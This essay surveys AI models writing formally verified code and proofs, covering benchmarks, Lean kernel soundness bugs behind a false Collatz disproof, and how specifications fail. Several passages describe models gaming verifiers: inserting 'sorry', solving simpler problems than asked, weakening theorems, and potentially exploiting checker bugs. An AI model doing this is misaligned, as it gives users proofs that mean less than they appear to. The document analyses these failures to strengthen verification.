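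Fiat Cryptography, a project from MIT, generates code that does the arithmetic for encrypted connections. A common method of encryption multiplies numbers of up to 255 bits and keeps the remainder after division by 2^255 − 19. Most processors handle 64 bits at a time, so the code must split each number, often into five pieces of 51 bits, and carry digits between them. Experts used to write this code by hand for each divisor and type of processor, and a rare carrying mistake can escape testing.

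With Fiat Cryptography, people write the general method once in the proof assistant Rocq and prove it correct. Given a divisor and word size, the software then derives specialised code through steps that provably preserve the result. Google adopted some of this verified arithmetic code in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library of its Chrome browser. Fiat Cryptography does little searching because people supply the algorithm. It is close to what Solar-Lezama calls correct-by-construction synthesis, which never considers a potentially incorrect program.

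In all three cases, the programs are small and the desired result is easy to state with a few examples, an existing program or an equation. Most software is different. For example, no short equation or existing program defines what a good new email program should do.

These systems were also narrow by construction. Flash Fill can only produce programs that rearrange text, since its language contains nothing else, and a superoptimizer can only replace one calculation with another. This is attractive to anyone who wants useful AI without general agency, because people can know what kinds of program a synthesizer might produce before it runs. But widening the grammar to cover more tasks also enlarges the search. When Alur and colleagues gave their synthesizers grammars with more operations than a problem needed, every synthesizer slowed down on at least some problems.

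## Language models that write code with its proof

A language model trained on large amounts of code can propose a likely program directly, instead of working through candidates from the shortest up. It therefore does not need a small grammar to keep the search manageable, and can write in an ordinary programming language. The program may be wrong, so a verifier still has to check it.

### The generate-check-repair loop

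Bursuc used a simple version of the current method. In one task, a program receives two numbers as lists of binary digits and must return their sum in the same form. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model receives the specification in a file with gaps for the code and the proof.
2. The model fills the gaps. In Dafny and Verus it writes code with annotations such as loop invariants, and in Lean it writes a program and the steps of a proof.
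3. A script looks for attempts to get around the check. In Lean, for instance, the word "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof.
4. The verifier checks the completed file. If the file passes, the task is finished.
5. If it fails, the model receives the error messages and writes a new version.

The loop ends when a version passes or the allowed attempts run out. Bursuc allowed five attempts on most tasks and ten on an especially hard group.

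Having a model repair its program from error messages resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, but an error message gives only a hint, whereas a counterexample rules out whole groups of programs. Some models make little use of these hints. Zhao and colleagues gave models up to 15 rounds of repair. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over those rounds, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three.

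For strong models, repairing a failed proof works much better than starting over. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, compared the two on 200 programs that needed proofs. GPT-5.5 proved 20.5 percent of them correct with ten independent attempts at each, and 48.5 percent with ten rounds of repair.

Newer systems mostly use agents that decide when to run the verifier, search a library or test an idea. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), from the software company Galois, describes a coding agent that built the project, read the error messages from the proof assistant Lean, and tried again until the proof passed. Lean's strictness makes it hard for people to use but gives an agent detailed feedback.

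*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyProver, in which an agent can hand parts of a proof to other agents, which can delegate in turn. Each helper works separately and can return only a finished lemma (a smaller theorem that helps to prove the main one), so its failed attempts don't clutter the first agent's memory. The hardest proofs took more than 300 helpers. The helpers can't alter the theorem, and a separate program checks the final proof.

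### Why loop invariants are hard

VeriContest includes the task of reversing the digits of a number. The program keeps two numbers, cur and res. At the start, cur is the input and res is 0. The loop is short:

> while cur is not 0, move the last digit of cur to the end of res

For the input 123, the values change like this:

| | cur | res |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 123 | 0 |
| After one pass | 12 | 3 |
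| After two passes | 1 | 32 |
| After three passes | 0 | 321 |

A proof must cover every input, so it has to work for an arbitrary pass through the loop. It can use only the facts about earlier passes that are in the loop invariant. The invariant must therefore hold before and after every pass and be strong enough to imply the specification when the loop ends.

Many natural guesses fail. "res is never negative" is true throughout, but it doesn't show that the final digits are right. "res is the reverse of the input" would be enough at the end, but it is false until then. A suitable invariant has to describe the unfinished work as well:

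> adding the remaining digits of cur to the end of res, last digit first, gives the reverse of the input

This holds at the start, when all the digits remain. After one pass, cur is 12 and res is 3, and adding the digits of 12 to the end of 3 in the order 2, 1 gives 321. Each pass adds the next of these digits, so the statement stays true. When cur reaches 0, no digits are left to add, and res is the answer.

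The benchmark's program must also handle negative inputs and return 0 when the reversed number does not fit into 32 bits. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found essentially this invariant without seeing the benchmark's own proof. The model needed about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean.

Most programs in the benchmark need several invariants that fit together. The median problem has 33 lines of code, 94 lines of proof and 12 loop invariants, and one problem has 157 invariants. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) found that the models it tested generated a correct invariant in at most 78 percent of cases, but repaired an incorrect one in at most 16 percent.

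### The effect of the language

The vericoding benchmark of September 2025 contains 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They come from programming exercises, older verification benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical software. For each specification, the model writes the program and its proof. Most tasks take fewer than 100 lines of code.

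Bursuc reports success rates of 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. These figures count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model reached 68 percent in Dafny, 31 percent in Verus and 18 percent in Lean.

The same caution applies to the rise from 68 to 96 percent on existing Dafny programs, because the first figure is the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, and the second combines the results of several models. The best single model in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89 percent, which is still rapid progress.

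Dafny is easier partly because its integers can be as large as necessary. Verus checks Rust programs, whose integers have fixed sizes, so the model also has to prove that no calculation overflows. Both tools leave much of the reasoning to an SMT solver, while Lean requires more explicit proof steps. Bursuc also suspects that models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics.

The vericoding tasks differed between languages, however, so differences in difficulty could have affected the scores. ALGOVERI (Zhao et al., February 2026) removed this problem by using equivalent expert-written specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages. The languages still ranked in the same order, with Gemini 3 Flash solving 40.3 percent in Dafny, 24.7 percent in Verus and 7.8 percent in Lean.

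The model also made different kinds of errors in each language. In Dafny, it soon wrote valid code and spent the later rounds on the logic. In Verus, it kept making syntax errors, and in Lean, it often cited theorems that do not exist.

All three scores are lower than in the vericoding benchmark because the algorithms are harder. One task is to insert an entry into a red-black tree, which stays balanced so that searches are fast. It is fairly easy to prove that a single rearrangement of neighbouring entries keeps them in order, but the proof of the insertion has to show that the entire tree stays balanced.

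The scores also depend on what counts as success. Dafny accepted 55.8 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's solutions, but an AI judge then rejected some for cheating or for using a simpler algorithm than the task named. A simpler algorithm can still meet the specification, though it may be too slow to use. The agent studied in *AxDafny* (2026) wrote verified Dafny programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming-contest problems, but only six of those programs passed the contest's own tests when converted to Python. Of the others, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory.

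### The effect of what the model receives

VeriContest, published in May 2026, shows how much the score depends on which parts the model has to write. It consists of 1,006 problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces, with specifications, Rust programs and Verus proofs. Xie and colleagues tested ten models, with one attempt at each task. GPT-5.5 achieved the best score on each of these four:

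| The model receives | The model writes | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Description in English | Program | 97.51% |
| Description in English | Specification | 57.16% |
| Specification and program | Proof | 13.82% |
| Description in English | All three | 6.76% |

The last score is low mainly because failing any one part means failing the whole task. If success at each part were independent, the expected score would be the product of the first three rates, 7.7 percent, which is close to the measured 6.76 percent.

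Formal specifications were less useful to the models than English descriptions. When GPT-5.5 received only the specification, its score for writing the program fell from 97.51 to 77.44 percent. Models often caused errors by copying number types into the program that exist only in specifications. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models saw many programming problems in English during training but few formal ones.

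In real software, a specification can help a great deal if someone else writes it. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used AI to add formal specifications and proofs to 500 reported problems in existing Python projects. In one, a plotting library cut off parts of a chart because it calculated the chart's limits from a simplified set of points. The specification requires every edge of the plotted area to touch the outermost point on that side. The proof covers a model of the changed code and relies on assumptions about how unchanged functions behave.

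Without a specification, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote corrections that passed the project's hidden tests in 85.0 percent of cases. When Ma and colleagues had other AI systems search for inputs that made the corrections fail, only 58.2 percent held up. Asking the model to write its own specification and verify its corrections against it left the pass rate on the hidden tests almost unchanged, at 83.8 to 85.6 percent depending on the verifier. Supplying a correct specification raised the pass rate to 94.0 to 96.2 percent.

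Some of that gain came from the error's location, because the specification shows which functions to change. Giving the model only the location raised the score to 88.2 percent, so most of the gain came from the rest of the specification.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python, built around this weakness. The model has to work from its own specification throughout. It succeeds only if that specification covers every listed requirement and the program verifies against it, so it gains nothing by leaving out a difficult requirement.

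### Results since May 2026

Models soon beat many of these scores. An early example is *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 on 423 Lean tasks from three of the vericoding benchmark's collections. The model solved 60.3 percent within 10 iterations and 95.0 percent within 50.

In October, Serbanuta and colleagues took the specifications and programs from VeriContest, translated them into Lean, and had Claude Opus 5.5 write the proofs. It proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, 71 percent of them at the first official check. They also gave it the benchmark's original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest proofs. It proved 49 of these within ten attempts, including 18 on the first attempt.

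EasyProver, running on Claude Fable 5, settled all 77 ALGOVERI problems in Lean the same month. It was given each program and had to write only the proof. A problem also counted as settled if EasyProver proved that the theorem was false.

| Tasks | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on very large numbers, in Lean | 12.9%, September 2025: any of nine models, 10 attempts each (Bursuc) | 87.1%, May 2026: GPT-5.4, 50 iterations (*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*) |
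| VeriContest proofs, in Verus | 48.5% of a 200-problem sample, May 2026: GPT-5.5, 10 rounds of repair (Xie and colleagues) | 98% of the 50 with the longest proofs, October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, 10 attempts (Serbanuta and colleagues) |
| ALGOVERI, in Lean | 11.7%, February 2026: GPT-5.3 Codex, writing program and proof (Zhao and colleagues) | 100%, October 2026: Claude Fable 5, program supplied (Ganguly and colleagues) |

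More attempts explain only part of the improvement. In the VeriContest comparison, both models had about ten tries, and the newer one faced harder problems. In a smaller test by Serbanuta and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the theorems it attempted, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight to ten out of ten, depending on how much effort it used.

Leaked answers could have helped the model with the Verus proofs, which had been public since May. They are less likely to explain the Lean results, because nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems. The model might have remembered an invariant from a Verus proof, but it would still have had to write the rest of the Lean proof.

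Ganguly and colleagues generated new theorems so that existing answers could not be reused. They had an AI write Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, translated the solutions into Lean, and had another agent write statements to prove about them. EasyProver proved 52.7 percent of a sample of 2,000 statements, with a limit of 30 minutes each. It did best on statements about special cases, at 84.1 percent, and worst on full contracts for what a program should do, at 31.0 percent.

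This is far below the perfect score on VeriContest, although both sets consist largely of LeetCode problems in Rust and use the same translation tool. The time limit probably explains little, since Opus 5.5 took more than ten minutes on only about 50 of its 1,325 theorems. How the problems were selected may matter more. Xie and colleagues discarded any problem that an AI and a human expert could not verify within about 40 minutes, so every problem in VeriContest had a known, fairly accessible proof. Nobody had proved the new statements beforehand, and some may be false.

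A high score can also mean that the verifier had little to check. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 on short programming exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of the accepted ones had no postcondition, a condition the result must satisfy. Dafny checked things such as whether these programs would stop, but not whether their answers were right. Bursuc inspected a sample of successes from the vericoding benchmark by hand and found that about 9 percent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 percent had poor translations.

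Recent scores for the whole task remain low, though they come from an older model. Vempaty and colleagues built a system in which seven agents divide the planning, specifying, programming and proving. Using Claude Opus 4.7, the system succeeded in 7.79 percent of its attempts at VeriContest's LeetCode problems, compared with 1.88 percent for the same model in a single attempt without the system. Opus 5.5 was given finished specifications and programs when it got its perfect score in October, so that result does not show how well it would do from an English description.

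### From single functions to whole projects

Most of these benchmarks consist of short, separate programs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) tested larger ones. It adapted 43 software projects into Lean, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. One example is a simple bank, in which a newly created account must have a balance of zero. Creating an account and reading its balance are separate functions, so the proof has to cover both.

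The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects. Every agent failed on ten of them, even when Ye and colleagues supplied the programs and asked only for proofs. Those ten tended to have properties that involve several parts of the program, such as consistency between the two sides of a communication protocol. The agents tried to prove each specification separately, but the proofs needed a shared collection of lemmas.

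In some projects, it helped to have an agent write the program as well as the proof, because it could replace a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. In harder projects it hurt, because a change to one function often broke proofs elsewhere.

Agents do much better when they are given lemmas prepared in advance. *VeriBase* (2026) describes software that collects lemmas from successful proofs, generalises them and stores them in a library. On VeriSoftBench, a set of proof tasks from existing Lean projects, the library raised the average success rate of three models from 56.3 to 77.0 percent. One of the models, GLM 5.2, reached 81.0 percent with the library, close to the 84.0 percent it reached with lemmas written by people.

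In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (October 2026), stronger agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 tasks selected from that benchmark. The study did not test the other 400 tasks.

### Proofs in mathematics and in software

AI systems have also done very well at proving mathematical theorems. EasyProver wrote Lean proofs for all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Ganguly and colleagues list two other systems that did the same.

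But an olympiad problem takes only a few sentences to state and uses definitions that mathematicians have long agreed on. A theorem about software refers to the program, so understanding it requires the definitions of the program's functions and data. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) reports that proofs of problems from the Putnam, an American mathematics contest for students, rely almost entirely on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, while proofs about a real software project depend heavily on definitions found only in that project.

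The steps in a proof about software are often simpler than those in mathematics, but there are more of them to keep track of. A mathematician can add two integers without further thought. Ganguly and colleagues explain that a proof about a translated Rust program must show that the sum fits into the available bits, that no list index is out of range, and that the program never divides by zero. Each requirement may be easy to prove, but a loop's invariant must contain enough information to prove all of them.

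Early evidence suggested that skill at mathematics would not carry over well to proofs about software. AI provers that did well on mathematics transferred poorly to the software tasks in VeriSoftBench, released in February 2026. Galois similarly reports that in 2025, models trained to prove single Lean theorems were little help in formalising a research paper about concurrent programs, but a general coding agent could do much of the work.

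General models have since become good at proving both mathematical theorems and properties of software. EasyProver, which uses a general model without extra training, proved 669 of 672 Putnam problems and settled 597 of 600 theorems from industrial software verification. This makes it unlikely that software proofs need a fundamentally different kind of AI. Progress in mathematics may not have caused the progress in software, however, since the same models also improved at programming.

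The definitions in software also keep changing. In the Galois project, a theorem turned out to be false because of the data type chosen earlier. To correct it, the agent had to replace the type and rewrite several definitions and proofs, which it managed on its second attempt under close supervision. Its rare misunderstandings of the theory did more harm, because they caused no error in Lean and spread into later work. The supervising engineer thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

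Models have improved greatly since then, but the main benchmarks do not test this kind of work. They keep the specification fixed while the agent writes its proof. Users of a real program keep asking for new features, and each one can change both the program and the theorem about it.

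## What a checked proof leaves unchecked

By late 2026, language models were writing proofs much longer than anyone would read, so people had to rely on proof checkers. The case for verified programs depends on two assumptions, that checking a proof takes little compute and that it does not matter who wrote it. Both largely hold, but they concern only whether the theorem follows from the axioms.

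### Finding a proof and checking it

A language model may try thousands of ideas before one works, but the proof checker receives only that one. In Metamath, each step of a proof names a rule or an earlier result. The checker substitutes expressions for the variables in it and checks that the symbols match those the step requires. The checker does not have to work out why the author chose the step, so it can be written in 300 lines of Python.

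If a proof has 50 steps and the author can choose among ten moves at each, a blind search has 10^50 possible sequences to consider, while the checker follows only one. Good authors don't search blindly, but finding a proof is still usually far harder than checking it.

The result of the check does not depend on who wrote the proof, so a dishonest author can succeed only if the checker has an exploitable error or the theorem does not mean what people think it means.

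Checking very large proofs takes substantial computing resources. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that one checker gets through all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a mathematician's attempt to compile that proof, which means having Lean rebuild and check all of it. The attempt ran out of memory, and Anthropic then provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions another project of more than 50 million lines and warns that the current way of running independent checkers does not scale to such sizes.

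### The layers of the trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it appears to mean. For a program in use, it has at least six layers:

| Layer | What an error can do |
|---|---|
| Proof checker | Let a false theorem pass |
| Axioms, which a proof may assume without justification | Make false theorems provable; if the axioms contradict each other, make every theorem provable |
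| Definitions and specification | Produce a valid proof of something nobody wanted |
| Compiler and runtime, the support code that manages memory and other resources | Make the running program behave differently from the one in the proof |
| Model of the processor and operating system | Make the proof inapplicable to the real machine |
| Unverified code around the verified part | Pass on bad data, mishandle correct results or crash |

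With automatic verifiers such as Dafny, the first layer is much larger than a 300-line checker. It includes the software that turns code into formulas and usually the SMT solver. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in a widely used solver. The error could invalidate proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which use cryptography to establish a fact without revealing the data behind it.

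### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. It also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language.

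The disproof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces it to an error in Lean's proof checker, the kernel. To handle a data type defined in terms of itself, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees, the checker builds an auxiliary version of the type. If the original had a parameter that its contents never used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary version, and the checker never examined it. A proof's author could put a meaningless expression in that parameter and derive a contradiction, from which any theorem follows.

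Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the error, because an earlier stage of Lean rejects the expressions that cause it. The exploit needed a metaprogram, code that runs while Lean processes a file, to send the definition directly to the checker. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

Nanoda did check the neglected part, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept an expression in the false proof. Kumar could not rule out that the AI had seen a public report of the nanoda bug.

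De Moura considers the suggestion to restrict metaprograms misguided, because an attacker can also write Lean's stored proof files directly or alter the computer's memory. The checker must therefore run separately from the author's code and reject bad proofs by itself.

More errors soon came to light. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists fixes for five confirmed soundness bugs, errors that let false theorems pass, in that August release. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes de Moura as saying "This is going to keep happening", because AI is so good at exploiting such errors.

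In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, argues instead for smaller checkers. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant had accepted. Isabelle constructs complicated data types from a few basic axioms, so mistakes in that construction cannot produce a contradiction. Lean builds the rules for such types into its checker, which is where the error occurred.

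Two days after Paulson's essay, de Moura reported some evidence for independent checkers. An OpenAI researcher had used a cybersecurity AI to find further mistakes in Lean's checker, and nanoda caught all of them. However, these mistakes turned up in a deliberate search, not in a false proof that someone had tried to pass off as real.

Lean's developers have since tried to remove such errors by proof. In October they released con-leche, a Lean checker that Claude wrote and proved correct under close human supervision. The proof shows that con-leche never accepts a contradiction, assuming set theory is consistent. Con-leche is an example of verified program synthesis, and it uses fewer instructions than the official checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used con-leche to help check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.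 The official checker had to check con-leche's own proof, so con-leche does not entirely remove the need to trust the official checker.

### Compilers, runtimes and hardware

Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore had AI translate it into Rust and prove that the translation follows the same method. An error in Lean's runtime is unlikely to also exist in Rust's, so checking a proof with both versions guards against such errors.

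Such errors do occur. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's check marks beside it. The error was in a basic Lean function for extracting parts of text, not in the proof checker.

The verified version of the compression library zlib depended on another faulty part of Lean, its runtime. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes a weekend experiment in which a Claude agent tried to break the library by running it on altered files. The experimenter had first removed the theorems so that Claude would not give up on code it knew to be verified. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code but found one in Lean's runtime.

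To store n bytes, Lean's runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. The largest number that fits into 64 bits is 2^64 − 1, and adding 24 to it wraps around to 23. A tiny ZIP file with a stated content size of 2^64 − 1 bytes therefore made the runtime request only 23 bytes, and the runtime could then write past the end of them. Every version of Lean up to then had this error. The theorem about compression was still true, but it relied on a runtime that handled memory correctly.

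Hardware can fail in a similar way. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives the example of RowHammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses one row of a memory chip until bits in neighbouring rows change. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not apply to a chip under this attack. The theorem could include a more detailed model of the chip, or of a reactor if the program controls one, but its statement would be much longer, and somebody would have to check that the model is right.

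### Unverified code around the verified part

Most verified programs work alongside code that nobody has verified. In the zlib experiment, Claude also crashed the program with a ZIP file whose contents were listed as several exabytes. Nobody had proved any theorems about the code that reads ZIP archives, and it requested that much memory without comparing the listed size with the file's actual size.

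In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such weaknesses in three distributed systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay coordinated even if messages arrive late or not at all. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

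The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the thin layer of code that connects each verified part to the rest of the computer. More than eight months of work, including a targeted search, found no errors in the verified protocols. The proofs therefore worked well where they applied, but users depend on the whole system. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* points out that a verified system still needs an unverified operating system to send its messages.

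The cryptographic library libcrux is a more recent example. Its maker, Cryspen, advertised that it "has been formally verified" and offered "the highest level of assurance". In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, reported several security flaws in the library. It also recalled a late-2025 incident in which libcrux gave wrong cryptographic results on certain platforms without warning. By early March, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) counted eleven vulnerabilities disclosed in about a month. They affected encryption and digital signatures, and some were in the formally verified specifications.

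These findings do not mean that eleven proofs were invalid. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges that some of libcrux is unverified, including handwritten code on top of verified code. Users must also trust the verification software, the compilers and the system libraries. But a buyer who read only the advertising could easily have assumed that the proofs covered everything.

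### Tests for AI-written proofs

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, 290 of them with Lean code. The Xena Project's post responds to claims that such results must be correct because Lean checked them. It recommends four tests, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises as questions:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the claim in ordinary language?
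2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second proof checker agree?

People make mistakes in Lean too, but they rarely try to fool the checker. An AI trained to get proofs accepted may learn to exploit any weakness that helps. It can also write far more code than people can review. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones. This is a precaution, as Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

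The Xena post describes compiling the Fermat proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete every file on the computer. Even code that compiles without errors may not prove the theorem. In a Lean forum discussion of a project by the AI company DeepSeek, Rute (2025) points out that if Lean silently drops a theorem, the checker has nothing to reject.

Lean can expose several other tricks by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. A normal proof needs at most three standard axioms. A gap marked "sorry" anywhere in the argument appears as an extra axiom, as does any assumption the author has added. The list does not reveal errors in the checker, though. Brossard used the bug behind the false Collatz disproof to prove that 0 = 1, and Lean listed no axioms for the proof.

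A Lean tool called comparator combines most of these defences. Someone the user trusts writes a file with the theorem but no proof, and the author submits a separate file with the proof. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, exports the proof and checks it outside the sandbox, where the author's code cannot interfere. It confirms that the theorem and all the definitions it depends on match the trusted file, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also runs several independent checkers, so an attacker would need an error that affects all of them, or a combination of errors like the one in the Collatz case.

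Comparator cannot determine whether the trusted file states the right theorem, so people still have to read it. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In about 38 of OpenAI's 290 papers with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but readers could easily assume so. Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to 26 Lean files behind its own web pages. Six checkers accepted every file, yet 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

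Reading the theorem can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This evidence is much weaker for software, because a mistaken specification is often easier to meet than the intended one.

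## Writing down what the program should do

A mistaken specification can be hard to notice even for a task as familiar as sorting a list of numbers. The obvious requirement is that no entry of the output is larger than a later one:

> for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no two entries in the output be in the wrong order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no entries. A proof checker will rightly accept a proof that the program is correct under this specification.

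The specification also has to connect the output to the input. It is not enough to require that both lists contain the same numbers, because the program could then turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. The counts have to match too:

> for every number v, the output contains v as often as the input does

For a list of integers, the two conditions together allow exactly one output. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which the program sorts only every third entry. The specification then needs a third condition, that all the other entries stay where they are.

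The specification still does not limit running time. A program could try every arrangement of the list until it found one in the right order. A list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 quintillion arrangements, and checking a billion of them per second could take 77 years. The program could also use any amount of memory or overwrite the original list. Yang and colleagues leave these matters out because they want specifications that apply to programs in any language.

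### Ways a specification can fail

| Kind of failure | Example for sorting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | The program only has to work on lists that are both empty and non-empty | Every program passes |
| Too weak | The output must be in order | A program that returns an empty list passes |
| Too strong | People of equal age must stay in their original order, though the user doesn't care | Some acceptable programs fail |
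| Inconsistent | Each entry must be smaller than the next, and the program must keep all entries | No program passes, because some lists contain repeats |
| Right, but about the wrong thing | The output must be in alphabetical order, but the user wanted numerical order | A verified program puts 10 before 9 |

Real examples are harder to spot. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI had to formalise a deliberately false statement, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem's assumption was never true, and the theorem could be proved despite its false conclusion.

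*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specification that is too weak. The program should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The AI's specification requires the result to have the right length but doesn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still meet the specification.

The effect of a mistake depends on whether it concerns the output or the permitted inputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. If the specification permits only lists without repeats, a verified program can return anything when a list contains a repeat, so a stricter condition on the inputs weakens the guarantee. If the specification instead omits the requirement that the list be sorted, the program has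 to handle unsorted lists too, and a correct binary search doesn't meet the specification.

A specification can also be too strong to be useful. A reader suggested to von Hippel that specification is easy if people draw the boundaries in the right places, and gave a sandbox for AI as an example. Von Hippel replied that the simple specification for a sandbox would rule out all web access, because any web access can have side effects. AI companies want to train their models to browse the web, so they would never use such a sandbox.

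Inconsistent requirements on the output are usually noticed, because the synthesizer cannot find a program that meets them. The synthesizer for Arm's bus exposed several inconsistencies this way. Inconsistent assumptions about the input are more dangerous, because they make the specification vacuous, so any program can be proved to meet it.

Tolmach and Klaus also report a case in which a good specification described the wrong system. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd implements Raft, an algorithm that keeps several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

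### How automatic search makes weak specifications worse

A human programmer asked to sort a list will not return an empty one, even if the specification allows it. A synthesizer given only the formula has no basis for preferring a real sorting program. If it tries short programs first, it will reach "return the empty list" long before any sorting algorithm. Requiring a proof makes a trivial result more likely, because trivial programs are also the easiest to prove correct. The arbiter that ignored all requests and alternated between its two clients was a solution of this kind.

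Language models usually receive a description in English as well, and they learned to program from human code, so they mostly write what the user meant. But Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) scored models on how exactly their specifications described their programs, and found similar behaviour. GPT-5 got the highest score, but many of its successful programs solved a simpler problem than the one the user had set.

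A hostile AI can exploit anything the specification leaves open. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that people need not trust the author of a verified program therefore applies only to the properties in the specification. *How to Solve Secure Program Synthesis* (von Hippel, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) discusses an extreme remedy, which the computer scientist John Regehr calls "zero-degree of freedom". People would specify every aspect of the program, so that the AI could only search for the single solution. This requires a complete specification, which many systems may not have.

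### Whether most systems have a specification

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* distinguishes difficult tasks from those that are merely expensive. A large, well-funded team of mathematicians could probably verify the GNU C compiler within a year, because researchers have already verified a smaller compiler. But nobody would know what to prove about a web browser, because no formal definition of a web browser exists. Galois doubts that anyone could write a precise and coherent one.

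Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (minimal operating-system cores) are the main exceptions. Their specifications tend to be mathematically simple and to stay the same when the software changes. Each system also has a clear boundary with its surroundings, and designers and users agree on what should happen there. These systems are also formal verification's main successes. Galois predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify all such systems and then get stuck.

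Other systems usually have too many specifications, each incomplete and in conflict with the others. Galois has asked clients for the specification of a large system and received anything from two slides to 7,000 pages of requirements. When Galois engineers found that a system behaved differently from the document, clients often said that the difference didn't matter or that they had changed that part six months earlier. Clients who tried to write a formal specification had to decide what the system should do in situations they had never considered.

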